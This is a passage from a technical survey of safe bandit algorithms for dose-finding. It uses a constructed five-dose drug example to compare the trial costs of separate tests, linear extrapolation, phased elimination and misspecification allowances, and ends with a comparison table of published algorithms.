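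Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Prudent-Banker*, do include a form of safety, again defined by comparison with a trusted baseline. Their algorithm mixes the baseline with a learning algorithm and gives the learner more weight once the data show that the baseline is inferior. Missing results could make this switch come at the wrong time, so the algorithm demands extra evidence of

(√(8D + 1) − 1)/q,

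where D is the sum of all delays and q is the smallest probability that the baseline gives to any arm. The total loss compared with the baseline then stays nearly constant, even if rewards change arbitrarily over time.

A small trial may be unable to produce the extra evidence. With 1,000 patients, a delay of 60 patients for each result and q = 0.25, the formula gives about 2,770, but the true difference can't exceed 1,000 because each patient adds at most 1. The algorithm would therefore probably keep most of its weight on the baseline throughout. The baseline also has to try every arm with some probability, so a hospital couldn't use its standard treatment alone as the baseline.

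## What each approach costs on one worked example

In this constructed example, a hospital can give a drug at doses of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units. The average risk is 0.09 times the dose, and the risk threshold is 0.25. The benefit rises with the dose, so dose 2 is the best safe arm, and only evidence about risk can rule out the three higher doses. Each confidence interval may miss the true value with probability 0.01.

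| Dose | Average risk | Safety gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | safe |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.07 | best safe arm |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.02 | unsafe |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.11 | unsafe |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | unsafe |

### Testing each dose separately

By the Hoeffding calculation in the first section, 2 ln(200)/Γ² trials are enough to show that a dose with safety gap Γ is unsafe. All of these trials are violations. The table also shows their total excess risk over the threshold and how many more side effects they cause than dose 2 would in the same patients.

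| Dose | Trials needed | Total excess risk | Additional side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26,500 | 530 | 2,380 |
| 4 | 876 | 96 | 158 |
| 5 | 265 | 53 | 72 |

Dose 3 accounts for 96% of the violations and 78% of the excess risk. Each patient on it faces a risk only 0.02 above the threshold, but the hospital needs a hundred times as many patients to rule it out as to rule out dose 5.

Dose 3 looks worse in the last column than it does by excess risk. Each patient on dose 3 has a risk 0.02 above the threshold, but 0.09 above what it would have been on dose 2. A hospital that would otherwise have used dose 2 should count the larger figure. Avery and colleagues' method limits the share of unsafe trials, and they note that it could be extended to other measures of harm.

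The length of the trial also limits the excess risk. If the hospital treats only 10,000 patients, dose 3 can add at most 200 to it. A dose with a much smaller gap would take longer to rule out but add less per patient. For 10,000 patients, the worst gap is about 0.033, which leads to an excess of about 326. Chen and colleagues prove that, whatever the gaps are, the regret of their doubly optimistic algorithm grows no faster than √(KT ln T) for K arms and T rounds, apart from smaller terms.

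Their gap-dependent bound has a main term of about 8,800 trials of dose 3 in 10,000 rounds, so the algorithm might use dose 3 for most of a run of that length.

If the hospital could give any dose between 1 and 5 units, the limit would be about 2.78 units, and some unsafe doses would always be too close to it to distinguish from safe ones using the data. In their work on the linear model, Chen and colleagues prove that regret and violations of order √T can be unavoidable when the choices are continuous, even on problems that look easy.

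### The same tests in phases

The hospital doesn't know the gaps, so it can't work out these numbers of trials in advance. If it starts with a tolerance of 1/2 and halves it each phase, it eliminates dose 5 by phase 4, dose 4 by phase 5 and dose 3 by phase 7.

With new data in every phase, up to 903 patients receive dose 5, up to 3,616 receive dose 4 and up to 57,871 receive dose 3. The total of up to about 62,400 violations is more than twice the 27,600 in the previous calculation. If the observed averages equal the true ones, the algorithm eliminates each dose one phase earlier, and about 14,500 patients take dose 3 before it is eliminated.

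### Predicting unsafe doses from a safe one

Now suppose the hospital knows that dose 2 is safe and that risk is proportional to dose, but doesn't know the slope. It can give everyone dose 2 and multiply the observed risk by 3/2 to predict the risk of dose 3, by 2 for dose 4, and by 5/2 for dose 5.

The error is multiplied too, as in the earlier prediction for 80 mg from trials at 20 mg. Ruling out dose x from trials at dose a therefore takes

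(x/a)²

times as many trials as testing dose x itself. This is the *extrapolation factor*.

| Dose to rule out | Trials at that dose | Extrapolation factor from dose 2 | Trials at dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26,500 | 2.25 | 59,600 |
| 4 | 876 | 4 | 3,500 |
| 5 | 265 | 6.25 | 1,660 |

The same patients provide evidence about all three doses, so the hospital needs a single sample of 59,600 patients on dose 2, not the sum of the last column. This sample is about 2.2 times as large as testing the three doses separately would take, but none of the patients in it receives an unsafe dose.

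The model also needs only one confidence interval, for the slope, so the chance of any error is at most 1%. With three separate tests, it could be up to 3%, and reducing that to 1% would take about a fifth more trials.

The extrapolation factor is below 1 when the dose being tested is higher than the dose whose risk is being predicted. With the same line, about 9,500 patients on dose 5 would be enough to rule out dose 3, compared with 26,500 on dose 3 itself. Testing dose 5 instead would reduce the number of violations but raise the total excess risk from 530 to about 1,900. So a linear model alone doesn't make an algorithm safe.

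A hospital that only wants to treat its patients well may not need to rule out dose 3. With a pessimistic safety test, it can keep giving dose 2, the best safe arm, and leave dose 3 uncertified indefinitely. With an optimistic test, it would keep trying dose 3 because of that dose's higher benefit. The 59,600 trials are necessary only if the hospital wants proof that no higher dose is safe.

### Starting one dose lower

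If only dose 1 is known to be safe, the hospital first has to certify dose 2. The safety gap of dose 2 is 0.07 and the extrapolation factor is 4, so this takes about 8,650 trials at dose 1.

Moving up to dose 2 still reduces the number of patients needed. Ruling out dose 3 from dose 1 alone would take about 238,000 patients, because the factor would be 9. After the move, each earlier patient on dose 1 still provides a quarter as much information as a patient on dose 2, so the hospital needs about 57,400 patients on dose 2. The total across both doses is about 66,100, not including a correction for using the first group's data twice.

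An intermediate dose would reduce the number of patients needed to certify dose 2 from about 8,650 to about 4,850. About 1,800 patients on dose 1 are enough to certify a dose of 1.5 units, and about 3,040 patients on that dose then provide the rest of the evidence for dose 2. Gradual increases can therefore reduce the number of trials even though the final safe dose is the same.

With tolerances that halve in each phase, the hospital certifies dose 2 by phase 6 and rules out dose 3 by phase 8, one phase later than with separate tests. The last phase alone could require about 174,000 patients, because halving takes the tolerance from slightly too large to much smaller than necessary. A planner who roughly knew the gap could avoid needing most of these patients by choosing the last tolerance to fit it.

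### A false certificate

All these reductions in violations depend on the line being correct. Suppose instead that the risks of doses 1, 2 and 3 are 0.08, 0.16 and 0.27. A line through the origin fits the first two doses exactly, but it predicts a risk of 0.24 for dose 3, which is below the threshold even though the dose is unsafe.

The table shows the interval for dose 3 after different numbers of patients have taken dose 2, if the observed average equals the true one.

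| Patients on dose 2 | Interval for dose 3 | Includes the true risk, 0.27 | Decision on dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.163 to 0.317 | yes | not certified |
| 10,000 | 0.216 to 0.264 | no | not certified |
| 100,000 | 0.232 to 0.248 | no | certified as safe |

When there is little data, the interval is wide enough to protect patients from the model's error. More data at dose 2 narrows the interval around the wrong value, and after about 59,600 patients the algorithm wrongly certifies dose 3 as safe. The stated error rate of 1% covers only random variation in the patients' results, not error caused by a bend in the risk curve. SafeOpt can make a similar mistake when its kernel is wrong.

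Results from dose 3 would eventually correct the error, but the correction is slower when many patients have already taken dose 2. Suppose the algorithm fits one line to all the data by least squares. After 100,000 patients on dose 2, it would give dose 3 to about 4,260 more patients before withdrawing the certificate. After a million patients on dose 2, it would give dose 3 to about 159,000 more. An algorithm that also kept a separate interval for dose 3 could prove the dose unsafe after about 6,600 patients, however many had taken dose 2.

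*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), which studies control systems, points out that a system stays safe if its model errs on the cautious side. If dose 3 had a true risk of 0.22, the line's prediction of 0.24 would be too high, but harmless. The line is dangerous when the true risk curve bends upwards, as an S-shaped curve does at low doses.

### Checking the line or allowing for error

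One remedy is to test the model before relying on it. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh and Chowdhury, 2017) gives an algorithm that first tests whether the arms' rewards are linear, then uses either a linear method or one that treats the arms separately. The paper also proves that any algorithm with the best possible regret on perfectly linear problems must have regret proportional to the number of rounds on some problems where only a few arms deviate from linearity.

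Such a test would help little here because the two safe doses lie exactly on a line, so trials at those doses can't reveal the bend. To detect it, the hospital would have to try dose 3, which the model was supposed to avoid. Also, the test's guarantee applies to deviations spread over many arms, while in this example the line may fail at a single dose.

Another remedy is to assume that every dose's risk lies within a known distance e of some line through the origin. A prediction of dose x's risk from data on dose a can then be wrong by up to (1 + x/a)e, even with unlimited data. The smallest e that covers the bent curve is 0.012. With e = 0.012, the upper limit on dose 3's risk never falls below 0.27, so the algorithm doesn't certify the dose.

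The allowance also has a drawback when the line is correct. The next table shows what happens with the original risks of 0.09 per unit if the hospital still allows for e = 0.012.

| Task | Safety gap | Allowance | Trials without allowance | Trials with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify dose 2 from dose 1 | 0.07 | 0.036 | 8,650 | 36,700 |
| Rule out dose 3 from dose 2 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 59,600 | impossible |
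| Rule out dose 4 from dose 2 | 0.11 | 0.036 | 3,500 | 7,740 |
| Rule out dose 5 from dose 2 | 0.20 | 0.042 | 1,660 | 2,650 |

The algorithm can use only the part of the gap that remains after subtracting the allowance. For dose 3 nothing remains, so no number of trials at dose 2 can establish whether dose 3 is safe. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) finds the same effect in a different task, identifying every arm whose reward is close to the best. Its bound on the number of phases subtracts a penalty from the gap, equal to 2√d times the largest deviation from the linear model, where d is the number of features. The bound applies only when the remaining gap is positive.

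The hospital can't avoid these extra trials by letting the algorithm learn how accurate the line is. Réda, Tirinzoni and Degenne (2021), in *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification*, study how to find the m arms with the highest rewards. They prove that an algorithm needs enough trials to handle the largest deviation it must allow for, even if the arms turn out to be perfectly linear. Without a known limit on the deviation, the model saves no trials compared with treating the arms separately. The same reasoning applies to risk, because if dose 3 may lie any distance from the line, data from dose 2 don't help estimate how risky it is.

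The deviation limit is therefore more prior knowledge that the method requires, like a slope limit or a safe seed. For a new drug, the deviation limit may be as hard to justify as the line itself.

### The main algorithms side by side

The worked example separates the information an algorithm is given at the start from what it learns. Liaw and Plaut observe that methods with no violations generally assume both a safe fallback with a known margin and a limit on how badly any single choice can violate the constraint.

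R-COLTS, the resampling method in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, requires only that a safe action exist. Its regret bound doesn't depend on any action's safety margin, but its total excess risk can grow roughly as √T. It is much easier to compute than the earlier optimistic method for linear problems, which has to solve an NP-hard problem (a type with no known efficient general solution) in every round.

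In the table below, "none" means no violations with high probability, provided the starting knowledge is correct. The false certificate is an example of what can happen when that knowledge is wrong.

| Algorithm | Burden of proof | Source of evidence | Starting knowledge | Violations allowed | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly optimistic rule, Chen and colleagues | optimistic | each arm's own trials | none | yes, about ln T/Γ² trials per unsafe arm | updates after every trial |
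| Separate tests of reward and safety, Cai and Kandasamy | optimistic during the search, pessimistic for the final arm | each arm's own tests | none | yes, without a limit | rounds of up to four tests |
| BESIDE | optimistic during the search, pessimistic for the final arm, up to a tolerance | linear model | features of each arm | yes, without a limit | tolerance halves each phase |
| BOIN | optimistic | each dose's own results, plus rising toxicity | order of the doses by toxicity | yes, until the elimination rule applies | small groups of patients |
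| R-COLTS | optimistic | linear model | a safe action exists | yes, total excess of about √T | updates after every trial |
| Mixtures of arms, Pacchiano and colleagues | pessimistic for the mixture | each arm's own trials | one safe arm | single arms may be unsafe, but not the mixture's average | updates after every trial |
| SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues | pessimistic | Gaussian process and slope limit | safe seed, kernel, norm bound and slope limit | none | updates after every trial |
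| Safe-LUCB, Amani and colleagues | pessimistic | linear model | limit on the size of the weights | none | one random phase, then updates after every trial |
| SafeBAI-Linear | pessimistic | proportional risk for each drug | a safe dose of each drug | none | tolerance halves each phase |
| SafeBAI-Monotonic | pessimistic, with an allowance | rising risk and a slope limit | a safe dose of each drug and the slope limit | yes, up to a chosen excess | several dose steps at each tolerance |
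| Safe-PE, Hutchinson and colleagues | pessimistic | linear model | limit on the size of the weights | none | about log₂ T |
| ROFUL, Hutchinson and colleagues | optimistic for the direction, pessimistic for the distance | linear model | limit on the size of the weights | none | updates after every trial |
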